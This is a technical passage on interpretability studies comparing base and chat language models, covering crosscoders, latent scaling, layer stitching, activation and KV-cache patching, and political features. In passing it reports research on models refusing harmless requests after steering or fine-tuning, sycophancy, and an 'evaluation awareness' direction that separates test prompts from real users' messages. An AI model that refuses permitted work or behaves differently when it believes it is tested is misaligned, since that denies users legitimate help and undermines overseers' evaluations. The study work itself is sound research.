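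The training method may affect how much shared features change. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six preference-optimization methods to three small models and sorted the crosscoder features by length and angle. Most features survived every method, but DPO rotated more of the shared features and ORPO weakened many of them, though results differed between model families. The starting models were already chat models, and the study includes no causal tests. The weakening in the Llama model may simply be damage, since its average score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12 after ORPO.

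### How a shared feature can look chat-only

Minder and colleagues found two ways the L1 penalty can make a feature look chat-only even though the base model has it too.

The first is Complete Shrinkage, in which the penalty reduces a short base vector to zero. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 whenever it is active, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the feature's true size in one of the models is $c$, training chooses the decoder length $d$ that minimizes

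$$(c - d)^2 + 0.5\,d$$

The minimum is at $d = \max(0, c - 0.25)$, so this is the learned length. The following examples use invented sizes.

| True size, base | True size, chat | True $\Delta$ | Learned length, base | Learned length, chat | Learned $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

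In the top row, the base model uses the feature a fifth as strongly as the chat model, but the crosscoder gives the feature no base vector. The result is more misleading in the middle row, where the base model uses the feature half as strongly as the chat model and the learned $\Delta$ is still 1. The part of the base model's state that the feature should have explained ends up in the reconstruction error.

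The second artifact, Latent Decoupling, occurs when a concept has a chat-only feature but other features reconstruct it in the base model. ("Latent" is another word for feature.) In the simplest case, the crosscoder learns a base-only copy and a chat-only copy of one concept, and both are active on the same texts. As the calculation above showed, the L1 penalty is the same for two copies as for one shared feature. If both models represented abortion as a question of rights in the same way, a researcher who looked only at the chat-only copy could wrongly conclude that post-training had created this representation. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only features whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 1.

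### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To detect these false chat-only features, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. For each feature, they look for the multiple of its chat vector that best fits the base model's actual states over many tokens:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right\rVert^2$$

They calculate $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ the same way from the chat model's states and take the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. This ratio is near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for a feature equally present in both.

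If no other features interfere, latent scaling recovers the true proportions in the shrinkage example. In the top row of the table, the learned chat vector has length 0.75. The best multiples are $0.2 / 0.75 = 0.27$ for the base model and $1.0 / 0.75 = 1.33$ for the chat model, so $\nu$ is 0.2. In the middle row, $\nu$ is 0.5.

Two more ratios distinguish the artifacts. The error ratio uses the reconstruction errors instead of the full states, and a high value is a sign of Complete Shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio uses the reconstructions, and a high value is a sign of Latent Decoupling. Minder and colleagues count a feature as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

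They also replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of $n$ inputs, the crosscoder ranks all activations by $f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert)$, keeps the largest $nk$ and sets the others to zero. Without the L1 penalty, nothing pushes a short base vector to zero. BatchTopK also discourages duplicate features, because two copies of a concept use two of the $nk$ places when one shared feature would use only one.

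Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 100 active features per token.

| Chat-only features | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Error ratio | up to about 0.5 | almost 0 |
| Reconstruction ratio | overlaps with that of shared features | no overlap with shared features |
| Truly chat-specific | a minority | most |

Minder and colleagues compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 apparently chat-only features with the 3,176 BatchTopK features that had the highest relative decoder norm. The L1 crosscoder had produced more chat-only features, but more of the BatchTopK features were truly chat-specific at every threshold they tried. They found similar problems with the L1 penalty in Llama 3 models and in crosscoders that other researchers had trained. A chat-only feature from an L1 crosscoder is therefore weak evidence that post-training added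 anything, unless latent scaling confirms it.

### What the chat-specific features respond to

Many of the surviving features have a clear meaning. The table shows how strongly four of them responded to pairs of inputs in the chat template.

| Feature | Strong response | Activation | Weak or no response | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal questions to the model | "When were you scared?" | 57.1 | "When are people scared?" | 15.7 |
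| False claims by the user | The Eiffel Tower is in Texas | 48.0 | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | 0 |
| Requests for harmful instructions | "How to build a bomb?" | 75.8 | Harmless text | 0 |
| Stereotypes and prejudice | "I really don't like french people!" | 47.9 | "How to build a bomb?" | 0 |

Dumas and colleagues asked the chat model "How do I make cheese?" while steering it with some of these features. It refused, giving different reasons depending on the feature. One refusal mentioned safety, and another mentioned harmful stereotypes. Other chat-specific features respond to jokes, requests for a summary, missing information and the requested length of an answer.

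The stereotype feature is the most relevant to attitudes. If the base model continues a hostile remark about a group and the chat model objects to it, this feature could be part of the reason. In that case, the model's response to prejudice would have changed, but its associations with the group might not have.

The personal-question feature also responds to questions about the model's preferences. It might therefore be active for "What do you think about abortion?" but not for the unfinished sentence "Abortion access in America should be", and it might contribute to answers in which the model declines to take a side. Nobody has tested either possibility. None of the features Minder and colleagues single out represents a political party or a policy position.

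### How much of the behavior the features carry

Minder and colleagues also measured how far the features account for the chat model's behavior. They took 512 conversations with responses written by the chat model, replaced its layer-13 state with the base model's, and let the chat model's remaining layers finish the computation. The gap was the KL divergence between the resulting next-token predictions and the chat model's normal ones. (KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.) They then added the chat vectors of a set of features $S$ to the base state,

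$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}},$$

and checked how much of the gap disappeared.

Replacing the base model's entire reconstruction with the chat model's closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens measured. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders captured almost the same amount of the difference, but BatchTopK made the relevant features easier to find. When Minder and colleagues split the 3,176 BatchTopK features in half by relative decoder norm, the upper half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens and the lower half only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower half.

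These percentages cover only part of the difference between the two models. The layers above layer 13 came from the chat model throughout, so the gap excludes any change post-training made to them. If post-training changed how layer 20 reads out a political attitude, no set of layer-13 features could account for that change here. The conversations were also ordinary user requests, so a change in political answers might have little effect on the average.

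Much of the difference was also missing from the dictionary. Over full responses, transferring only the part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed about 60% of the gap, as much as transferring the reconstruction did. The two effects overlap, so the shares need not sum to 100%. In their follow-up, Dumas and colleagues trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder directly on the difference $h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$. Transferring its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, while transferring its error closed only 30%. They now doubt that crosscoders should be the default method. For attitudes, the autoencoder trained on differences seems better for finding what changed. But it doesn't have a decoder vector for each model, so a researcher has to check separately whether a direction already existed in the base model.

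### Features on template tokens

About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the special tokens of the chat template. To test how much these positions matter, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's layer-13 state at template tokens and the base model's state at all others. The remaining KL divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, equal to or slightly lower than when they used the most chat-specific half of the features. Some of the gap remained, so the chat model also differs at other tokens.

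If the models' stated attitudes already differ on the plain prompt, features that need template tokens are unlikely to be the cause, but they are obvious candidates if the difference appears only with the template. The training text for a crosscoder study of attitudes should include political statements both with and without the template, because a crosscoder that has seen few of them may lack features that distinguish them.

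### Dense features and a bias toward shared ones

Even without the two artifacts, crosscoders are biased toward shared features. In preliminary work on this problem at Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones (*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, 2025). Many of the exclusive features also responded to seemingly unrelated texts.

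They explain this as competition for limited space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in two models, while an exclusive feature reduces it in only one. An exclusive feature therefore has to be useful on more texts to be included, so it tends to combine several concepts. They tested this explanation on artificial data whose true features they knew. When a crosscoder with 1,024 features had to represent 700 true ones, the exclusive features were active more often than the shared ones. With 4,096 features for 450 true ones, this difference disappeared. Real language models probably resemble the first case, because they have far more features than any dictionary can hold.

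To fix this, they designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared from the start, giving each the same decoder vector in both models and a sparsity penalty 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. These features captured much of what the models had in common, so the others could represent differences. In a comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version, most of the features exclusive to one model then had a single clear meaning, usually related to chatbot behavior or tool use.

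Puzzlingly, the two models had almost the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones in both models responded to similar contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this symmetry with artificial features that existed in both models but were often active at different times. Because a crosscoder has only one activation per feature, it cannot easily represent a concept that is active on different inputs in the two models, and may learn a separate feature for each model instead. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell a new feature from an old one that has become active on other inputs. So a chat-only feature could be a sign of reinterpretation, with the chat model applying an old concept to a new kind of prompt.

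The bias also makes small changes hard to find. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (*Delta-Crosscoder*, 2026) added a loss term that trains only the non-shared features to predict the difference between the two models' activations. They tested the method on ten models, each fine-tuned to have one narrow, known peculiarity, and found a feature responsible for the peculiarity in all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in no more than five.

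One of the ten models had learned a false claim about a Kansas vote on abortion from synthetic documents. The original model correctly rejected the claim, but steering it with a single feature made it endorse the claim. This result shows that a crosscoder can find a change confined to one political topic, although the change was in a belief about an event, not an attitude toward abortion.

Kassem and colleagues also compared a model with an identical copy of itself. The relative norms of the non-shared features, calculated as a share of the summed lengths, stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature looked exclusive to one copy. Any study of attitudes could include this control. In Gemma 2 2B, the chat model's activations are generally larger than the base model's, so even the shared features have a $\Delta$ somewhat above 0.5.

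### Political features in models from different families

A Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into three parts before training. One part can rebuild only the first model's states, another only the second model's, and a shared part can rebuild both. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) developed it in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* to compare models with different architectures. On artificial data, it found more of the truly exclusive features than earlier crosscoders but usually also produced more false positives.

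Its political findings come from comparing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model, with Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Based on earlier research, Jiralerspong and Bricken had hypothesized that the models would differ ideologically, and they used automatically generated descriptions of the features to choose which ones to test.

| Model | Feature | Effect of steering | Training runs that found it |
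|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | More of it produces propaganda about Tiananmen Square, less of it a more truthful answer | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | Narrower narratives, such as the status of Taiwan or Hong Kong | More of it brings up the narrative in reply to a general prompt | 2 or 3 of 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | American exceptionalism | More of it turns a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority | 4 of 5 |

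Across 30 prompts, steering with either the Communist Party feature or the American exceptionalism feature strongly changed the answers of the model it belonged to and barely affected the other model. An ordinary crosscoder found only one broad, less exclusive version of the Communist Party feature.

These are the clearest political features from any crosscoder study so far, but they don't show what post-training does, because both models had already gone through post-training and they also differ in pretraining data and architecture. The American exceptionalism feature could have come from Llama's pretraining data. A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen-based DeepSeek model, has the same limitation. It found another Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model and a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

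To study changed attitudes, researchers would have to train this kind of crosscoder on a base model and its own chat version. Jiralerspong and Bricken report difficulties with such pairs in preliminary experiments, where they found similar exclusive features on both sides, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had described. The design also gives the dictionary exclusive parts even if the two models are identical, so a feature's place in one of those parts is not evidence of a difference. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive features do not correspond to meaningful differences in behavior, and they recommend using the method for screening, followed by causal tests.

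### Comparing the answers directly

A simpler approach is to give both models the same prompts and ask another language model how their responses differ. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with a method based on sparse autoencoder features. Both methods generated hypotheses, such as "Model A uses more tables", from responses to 1,000 real user prompts. A language model then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

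The two methods did about equally well on how often a hypothesis applied, how reliably it identified the right model, and how interesting it was. The language model's hypotheses were more general. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model found that one used more tables, while the feature-based method found more vertical bars and hyphens. Only the language model found that one fine-tuned model gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

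The result does not mean that crosscoders are unnecessary, because the study's feature-based method did not examine the internals of the models being compared. It passed their responses through a third model and compared the features active there. Both methods could find only differences visible in the text. Neither discovered that one test model had learned to assume users were female, because the assumption rarely showed in the responses.

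Comparing the two models' answers directly is an easy way to find topics on which their stated attitudes differ. The prompts would have to be about politics or social groups, since ordinary user requests rarely bring out such differences. An internal comparison can then use the questions that the models answered differently.

### When a chat-specific feature could be a gate

A chat-only feature that is active on political questions might be a gate, which detects a controversial topic and keeps the model from taking a side. It might instead just register the topic, or control the tone of the answer without affecting the position. Its decoder norms and the texts that activate it don't show which of these it does. The feature is a candidate gate only if removing it from the chat model restores the base model's answer.

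To remove feature $j$, researchers subtract $f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$ from the chat model's state at every token where the feature is active. As in patching experiments, researchers can express the result as a share of the difference between the models, this time starting from the chat model:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{s_{\text{removed}} - s_{\text{chat}}}{s_{\text{base}} - s_{\text{chat}}}$$

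Here $s$ is the model's lean on a set of statements and their reversals. Suppose the lean is 1.0 in the base model and 0.1 in the chat model, each measured in standard deviations of that model's own answers. The table gives four possible results with invented numbers.

| Lean after removal | Share restored | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 89% | The feature is a candidate gate |
| 0.1, but disclaimers disappear | 0% | The feature affects the style of the answer and not the position |
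| −0.8 | −100% | The feature affects the position but was not holding back the base model's lean |
| 0.1, nothing else changes | 0% | The feature only accompanies the change, or other features make up for its loss |

As a control, removing a random active feature of similar size should have little effect, and answers to unrelated questions should stay the same.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, ran a similar test for reasoning. They trained one copy of a Qwen base model with SFT and another with reinforcement learning on the same data. They then selected questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right, and looked for features that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model across all tasks. Disabling these features made the reinforcement-learning model worse, and amplifying them made the base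 model better. Researchers could follow the same steps for attitudes, using statements on which the base and chat models disagree, but none of these crosscoder studies did so.

Adding the feature to the base model is a useful second test, but it cannot replace the removal test. Kassem and colleagues found that adding a feature for harmful advice to the original models strongly induced such advice, while subtracting it from the fine-tuned models had a weaker suppressing effect. The base model might also fail to respond to an added gate because its later layers never learned to use that direction.

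Even if removing the feature restores the answer, reinterpretation could still be the explanation. If the feature represents "a user is asking an assistant a question", removing it could make the chat model continue the text as the base model would. The feature's position helps to distinguish a gate from reinterpretation. A gate should act after the statement, which researchers can check by swapping the models' states at later positions. Reinterpretation fits better if the feature is active before the statement, or if removing it changes how the model represents the statement.

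If the answer does not return, a gate may still exist in another layer or in the part of the activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. Gemma 2 2B also has several refusal features with different triggers, so removing one may leave others blocking the answer. Researchers should therefore remove related features together as well as one at a time.

The search should also include shared and base-only features, because the chat-only list would not show a partisan signal that post-training weakened. If the signal is weaker on every input, the crosscoder can represent this as a shared feature with a shorter chat vector and a $\Delta$ below 0.5. If it is weaker only in conversations with an assistant, the crosscoder may need an additional base-only feature for those conversations. Minder and colleagues left both kinds of feature largely unexplored.

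## Exchanging layers and internal states between the two models

Exchange experiments move whole layers or internal states from one model to the other, so they need neither a dictionary nor a probe. Removing a crosscoder feature, by contrast, tests only the part of an internal state that the dictionary has captured. If the base model gives the chat model's answer after receiving some of the chat model's states, those states are enough to produce the changed answer.

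### Stitching layers and patching states

Model stitching combines the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another. If $F_{1 \ldots \ell}$ stands for the first $\ell$ of $L$ layers, one of the two possible hybrids computes

$$h^{\ell} = F^{\text{base}}_{1 \ldots \ell}(\text{prompt}), \qquad y = F^{\text{chat}}_{\ell+1 \ldots L}(h^{\ell})$$

Researchers move the junction up a few layers at a time to find how many base layers it takes to bring back the base model's answer. However, stitching gives no information about positions in the prompt.

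In cross-model activation patching, researchers run one model, the donor, on a prompt and store its residual stream after layer $k$. They run the other model, the recipient, on the same prompt up to layer $k$, replace its states at chosen positions with the donor's, and then run the recipient's remaining layers. Replacing the states at every position is equivalent to stitching the donor's layers up to $k$ to the recipient's later layers, so, as Laubrock points out, the two methods are not independent tests.

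Inserting the chat model's internal states into the base model tests whether those states are enough to produce the changed answer, and the reverse swap tests whether the chat model needs them to produce it. Both tests measure how far the swap moves the recipient's score toward the donor's, as a percentage of the original gap between them. A result below 0% or above 100% means the modified model's score falls outside the range between the two original models.

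Even a share of 100% doesn't show where the change arose, because an exchange at layer 16 moves all the information a question token has collected from the text up to that layer.

### Why the parts fit without an adapter

Networks that started from different weights can represent the same information in different coordinates, so stitching their layers together usually requires an adapter, a small extra layer trained to translate between them. But a chat model inherits its coordinates from its base model. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B have similar activations at matching depths on web text. The later layers were much less similar on prompts with instructions, so researchers should check the similarity on the prompts they plan to use.

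Laubrock measured the fit with centered kernel alignment, which is 1 if two models arrange the same inputs identically apart from a rotation. In OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, the text positions scored between 0.97 and 0.999, and the answer position scored between 0.44 and 0.99. With 238 texts and about 4,000 coordinates, the measure overestimates similarity, so the difference between positions is more informative than the values near 1. The stitched models still predicted ordinary text well.

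Because this measure ignores rotations, it cannot rule out that post-training rotated the coordinates. Yifan Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, checked for that in five pairs of base and chat models. Fitting a rotation to align the two models' states changed the average effect of an exchange only from 1.609 to 1.615 logits. (A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities.)

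Laubrock's control statements on diverse facts test whether stitching damages judgments in general. No hybrid's $d'$ was more than 0.02 outside the range between the two original models' values in Apertus, or more than 0.08 outside it in OLMo 2.

### Authorship information that the answers did not use

Laubrock's main experiments use six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models read German texts and were asked whether a human or an AI had written them. The table gives the median $d'$ of probes at the answer position two thirds of the way up the network, and the range of $d'$ for the models' own answers to the plain prompt.

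| Texts | Number | Probes | Answers, base models | Answers, final models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages, first 25 words | 300 | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 103 | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 238 | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The probes separated human from AI texts well, but many of the answers were near chance or ranked the texts backward. Classifiers that only counted words did at least as well as the probes, so the unused information is largely ordinary features of vocabulary and style.

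Post-training lowered the $d'$ of the answers by 0.34 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.56. $d'$ fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text type. The average decline over three wordings of the prompt was 0.29, but $d'$ fell under all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 combinations. Post-training therefore tends to lower $d'$ across models and prompts, but does not reliably lower it in each model.

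When probes were moved between the base and final models, they lost at most 0.15 $d'$ at the text positions at any depth, averaged over models. At the answer position, they lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. We would expect this pattern if the readout had changed, but some of the evidence from the text positions is weaker than it looks. On the textbook summaries, 89% of the measurements at those positions came from probes already at the highest $d'$ the test could register, as did 67% on the newspaper segments. Such a probe can lose much of its margin without misranking any pair of texts. The chat messages are the informative case, and the largest loss on them in any model was 0.16.

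In some models, the answer position also held less information after post-training, even when measured with newly trained probes. In the final version of Gemma 3 4B, these probes' $d'$ on the textbook summaries was 0.90 lower than in the base model. So post-training had both reorganized the information at the answer position and reduced it.

### Early in the layers, late in the prompt

Laubrock combined layers from the base and SFT checkpoints of each of two 32-layer models, Apertus and OLMo 2, to find out which layers were responsible for the decline. The results are for the textbook summaries.

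| Network | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| SFT model | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base layers below, SFT layers above | 0.59 (8 base layers) | −0.01 (16 base layers) |
| SFT layers below, base layers above | −0.50 (8 SFT layers) | −0.48 (6 SFT layers) |

Replacing the first 8 layers of the Apertus base model with those of the SFT model was enough to remove its ability to tell the texts apart, although the other 24 layers still came from the base model. Post-training therefore changed more than the final steps, because otherwise the upper layers would have decided the outcome.

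Patching after layer 16 then showed which positions held the difference. The arrows in the table point from donor to recipient.

| States exchanged | Apertus, SFT → base | Apertus, base → SFT | OLMo 2, SFT → base | OLMo 2, base → SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.50 |
| Text | 0.43 | −0.11 | no effect | no effect |
| Question and answer cue | −0.42 | 0.41 | −0.61 | 0.04 |

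Exchanging the states at the positions after the text transferred the full difference between the two models, and more than that in three of the four cases, whereas exchanging the states of the text itself transferred none of it.

These results are consistent because the early layers also process the question, so a readout change can occur late in the prompt and still depend on early-layer weights. In Apertus, with upper layers from the SFT model, using the base model's attention blocks in the first 8 layers restored part of the old performance, and so did using its feed-forward blocks. This suggests that SFT changed both what the question positions retrieve from the text and what they compute from it.

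Patching at a single layer can miss a contribution from lower layers, so Laubrock repeated it at 12 layers. In OLMo 2, patching the text states had no effect at any of the 12. In Apertus, patching the SFT model's text states into the base model transferred 22 to 46% of the difference at layers 2 to 12, and none from layer 14 on. The text representation had therefore changed in the lower half of Apertus, which counts as rewriting under the definition used for the encoder $E$.

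In the lower layers, the internal states at the instruction before the text also accounted for part of the difference, up to about half in OLMo 2. The instruction names the two possible authors, human and AI, but the model has not yet seen the text, so these states can contain only its interpretation of the task. The answers may therefore have changed partly because the model interpreted the task differently, although the effect was inconsistent in one direction of exchange in Apertus.

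When the question came before the text, exchanging the text states at layer 16 still transferred little of the difference, between 3 and 22%. But the answer cue after the text accounted for the whole difference in only one of four cases, and for 42 to 49% in the others. The states before, within and after the text now contributed jointly.

### Hybrids that fall outside both parents

Some hybrids judged the textbook summaries reliably better or worse than both of the models they came from. Laubrock built 18 hybrids from each model, and this happened with six of those from Apertus and four of those from OLMo 2. A single SFT layer under 31 base layers gave Apertus a $d'$ of 0.73, above the base model's 0.43. With 8 SFT layers, $d'$ was −0.50, below the SFT model's −0.04. The probability of the two answer words also fell to 0.39, compared with 0.68 in the base model and 0.83 in the SFT model.

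That weakens the claim about early layers. In Apertus, SFT only brought $d'$ down to chance, so the hybrid that "abolished" the base model's discrimination did something the SFT model doesn't do. The control task doesn't resolve this problem, because its $d'$ values were between 1.37 and 1.78, far from chance, whereas the textbook judgments were so close to chance that a small disturbance could reorder the texts. The appropriate control would be a near-chance judgment that post-training had left unchanged, and Laubrock did not run one.

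The binary answers were uninformative too. In 23 of the 36 conditions with the plain prompt, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The $d'$ values describe small differences in log-odds that rarely changed the answer.

The chat messages provide better evidence about which positions carry the change. On these texts, SFT made Apertus worse, from −0.23 to −0.73, and OLMo 2 better, from −0.07 to 0.38. Copying the SFT states after the text into the base models moved them to −0.75 and 0.34, almost exactly the SFT models' scores, while copying the text states changed $d'$ by no more than 0.04. General damage would not be expected to reproduce both a decline in one model and an improvement in the other. Every stitched hybrid also scored within the range of its two parent models on these texts. But the change required the first 16 SFT layers here, not just the first 8. The evidence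 that the change is in the states after the text by mid-depth is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular set of early layers.

### Negated statements that post-training repaired

The negated statements, such as the one about Bokaro, are public, so anyone can rerun the experiment. Probes at the answer position distinguished true from false statements at or near the test's maximum score in every base and final model, but several base models gave less accurate answers. In OLMo 2, $d'$ for the answers rose from 0.80 to 3.36 with SFT, and Apertus went from a reversed ranking to a perfect one. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already classified the statements perfectly in their answers.

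A probe trained on ordinary statements ranked negated statements backward in the base versions of OLMo 2 ($d' = -1.28$) and Apertus (−1.43). This suggests that the base models had gone wrong by treating them as if "not" were missing. After SFT, the probe ranked negated statements correctly. It is unknown whether the base models' answers followed the probe's direction on individual statements.

Stitching located the repair in the middle layers, roughly 9 to 16 of 32. Patching at 12 layers showed that the repair took different routes through the model. The table gives the largest share of the repair that the internal states at the statement's tokens carried into the base model on their own, and the layer from which the states at later positions carried nearly all of it.

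| Model | Layers | Statement states, largest share | Nearly all after the statement from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 82% (layer 12) | layer 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 45% (layer 12) | layer 20 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 32 | 23% (layer 14) | layer 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 19% (layer 11) | layer 20 |

In OLMo 2, SFT changed how the model represents a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could use the new representation correctly. Putting the statement before the question made little difference, so the change did not depend on the model knowing the task in advance. This is a clear case of rewriting. The probes at the answer position could not have revealed it because they were at ceiling before and after SFT. In Apertus, most of the repair appeared at the answer cue. In Gemma 3 12B, the instruction and question before the statement accounted for 90% of the repair at layer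 16, which looks more like reinterpretation.

Gemma 3 4B shows why researchers need to swap states in both directions. Putting the final model's statement states into the base model produced at most 19% of the repair, but putting the base model's statement states into the final model removed nearly all of it, lowering $d'$ from 3.42 to 0.09. The new statement representation was therefore necessary for the repair but not sufficient. The Gemma results are less reliable than the others because both base models put only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability on the two answer words.

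### Late layers that depend on earlier ones

Other exchange experiments have found large effects in late layers. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou proposes a test of whether such a late change works by itself. It uses all four combinations of lower and upper layers. The score $Y$ is the logit of the chat model's preferred token minus that of the base model's preferred token, at the first point where the two models would write different tokens. With $U$ for the state from the lower layers and $L$ for the upper layers, the interaction is

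$$C = \left[Y(U_{\text{chat}}, L_{\text{chat}}) - Y(U_{\text{chat}}, L_{\text{base}})\right] - \left[Y(U_{\text{base}}, L_{\text{chat}}) - Y(U_{\text{base}}, L_{\text{base}})\right]$$

A value near zero means that the chat model's upper layers have the same effect whichever model supplied the state below.

In five pairs of base and chat models, joined at about 60% of their depth, the chat model's upper layers added 2.44 logits when run on its own lower layers but only 0.76 when run on the base model's. More than two thirds of the upper layers' effect therefore depended on changes in the lower layers. However, a large effect can also occur without those changes. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for mathematics, the upper layers added 3.28 logits on mathematical prompts when run on the model's own states and 3.43 when run on the base model's.

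To find a cause, Zhou trained pairs of models on identical answers in four formats, such as JSON or XML. In each pair, one model received the format request in ordinary words and the other received it as an arbitrary code like "::DAX::". Learning the codes raised the interaction by 5.56 logits in Qwen3 4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B. When training teaches a model a new way to interpret the prompt, its late layers may come to rely on that interpretation. A late-layer effect on stated attitudes is therefore weak evidence against reinterpretation unless it also appears when those layers receive the base model's states.

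In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou (2026) measured how far each layer's provisional prediction is from the model's final one. Chat models settle on their prediction later than base models do. Moving the chat model's late feed-forward blocks into the base model increased the distance from the final prediction by 0.34 nats in the last fifth of the network, while moving the early or middle blocks slightly reduced it. Random changes of matching size had almost no effect (0.003 nats).

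This doesn't contradict Laubrock's results, because when a prediction settles is a separate matter from its content. In a case study of Gemma 3 4B, putting the base model's late feed-forward blocks into the chat model made its assistant-style responses clearly worse, but accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell only from 0.517 to 0.483. The tone of an answer about abortion might therefore depend on different layers than the choice between "Agree" and "Disagree" does.

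### Exchanging stored attention states

In attention, each earlier position supplies a key vector, which determines how much later positions attend to it, and a value vector, which is the information it passes on. Models store these vectors in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. In a standard transformer, earlier positions affect later ones only through this cache. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) exchanged the cache between models to test whether a changed behavior comes from how the model processed the prompt or from how it writes the answer.

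Loos and Eberle fine-tuned three models on 12 narrow tasks with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights. They call the starting models "base", but these were already chat models. The results fell roughly into two groups.

| Behavior | Fine-tuned cache in the starting model | Starting model's cache in the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions, such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests | Behavior mostly appears | Behavior mostly disappears |
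| Dispositions, such as sycophancy or harmful advice | Behavior appears to a substantial degree | Behavior mostly disappears |
| Capabilities, such as converting spelling to pronunciation | Behavior mostly stays absent | Behavior mostly survives |

A version of Qwen2.5 7B trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, and the starting model never did. When the starting model used the fine-tuned model's cache for the prompt and the answer so far, its rate rose to 4.8%.

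A few positions had most of the influence, especially in the system prompt and the chat template. The last prompt token alone made a large difference for dispositions. These tokens were identical in every training example, and Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning writes the behavior into positions that are always present. Laubrock's plain prompts had no template, yet the difference still ended up after the text, where the prompt states the task.

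Stated attitudes seem closer to the dispositions than to the capabilities, which would suggest that they change because the model processes the prompt differently. But full post-training is much more extensive than LoRA on a narrow task, and the fine-tuned models relied less on their own cache with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning.

### Which stage of training carries the change

In most of Laubrock's comparisons, SFT produced most of the change and the later stages added little. On the textbook summaries, the $d'$ of OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 with SFT, then was −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 after reinforcement learning. Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 with SFT and stayed near zero through three more stages. One exception was the conversational version of OLMo 3, whose $d'$ for judgments of chat messages fell only with DPO, from −0.09 to −0.30.

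Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied a different property, whether the model internally distinguishes test prompts from real users' messages, across the training stages of OLMo 3. A direction in the base model already separated the two kinds of prompt, and SFT improved the separation. The directions after SFT, DPO and reasoning training had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another, but their cosine with the base model's direction was only 0.72 (about 44 degrees) in the 7B model and 0.83 (about 34 degrees) in the 32B model.

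The representation settled during SFT, but steering along the direction had a larger effect on the model's statements about being tested after each later stage. A representation and its influence on what the model says can therefore change at different stages. Both the 7B and 32B versions rarely mentioned being tested, and what they did say was almost unrelated to the direction's value on the same prompt.

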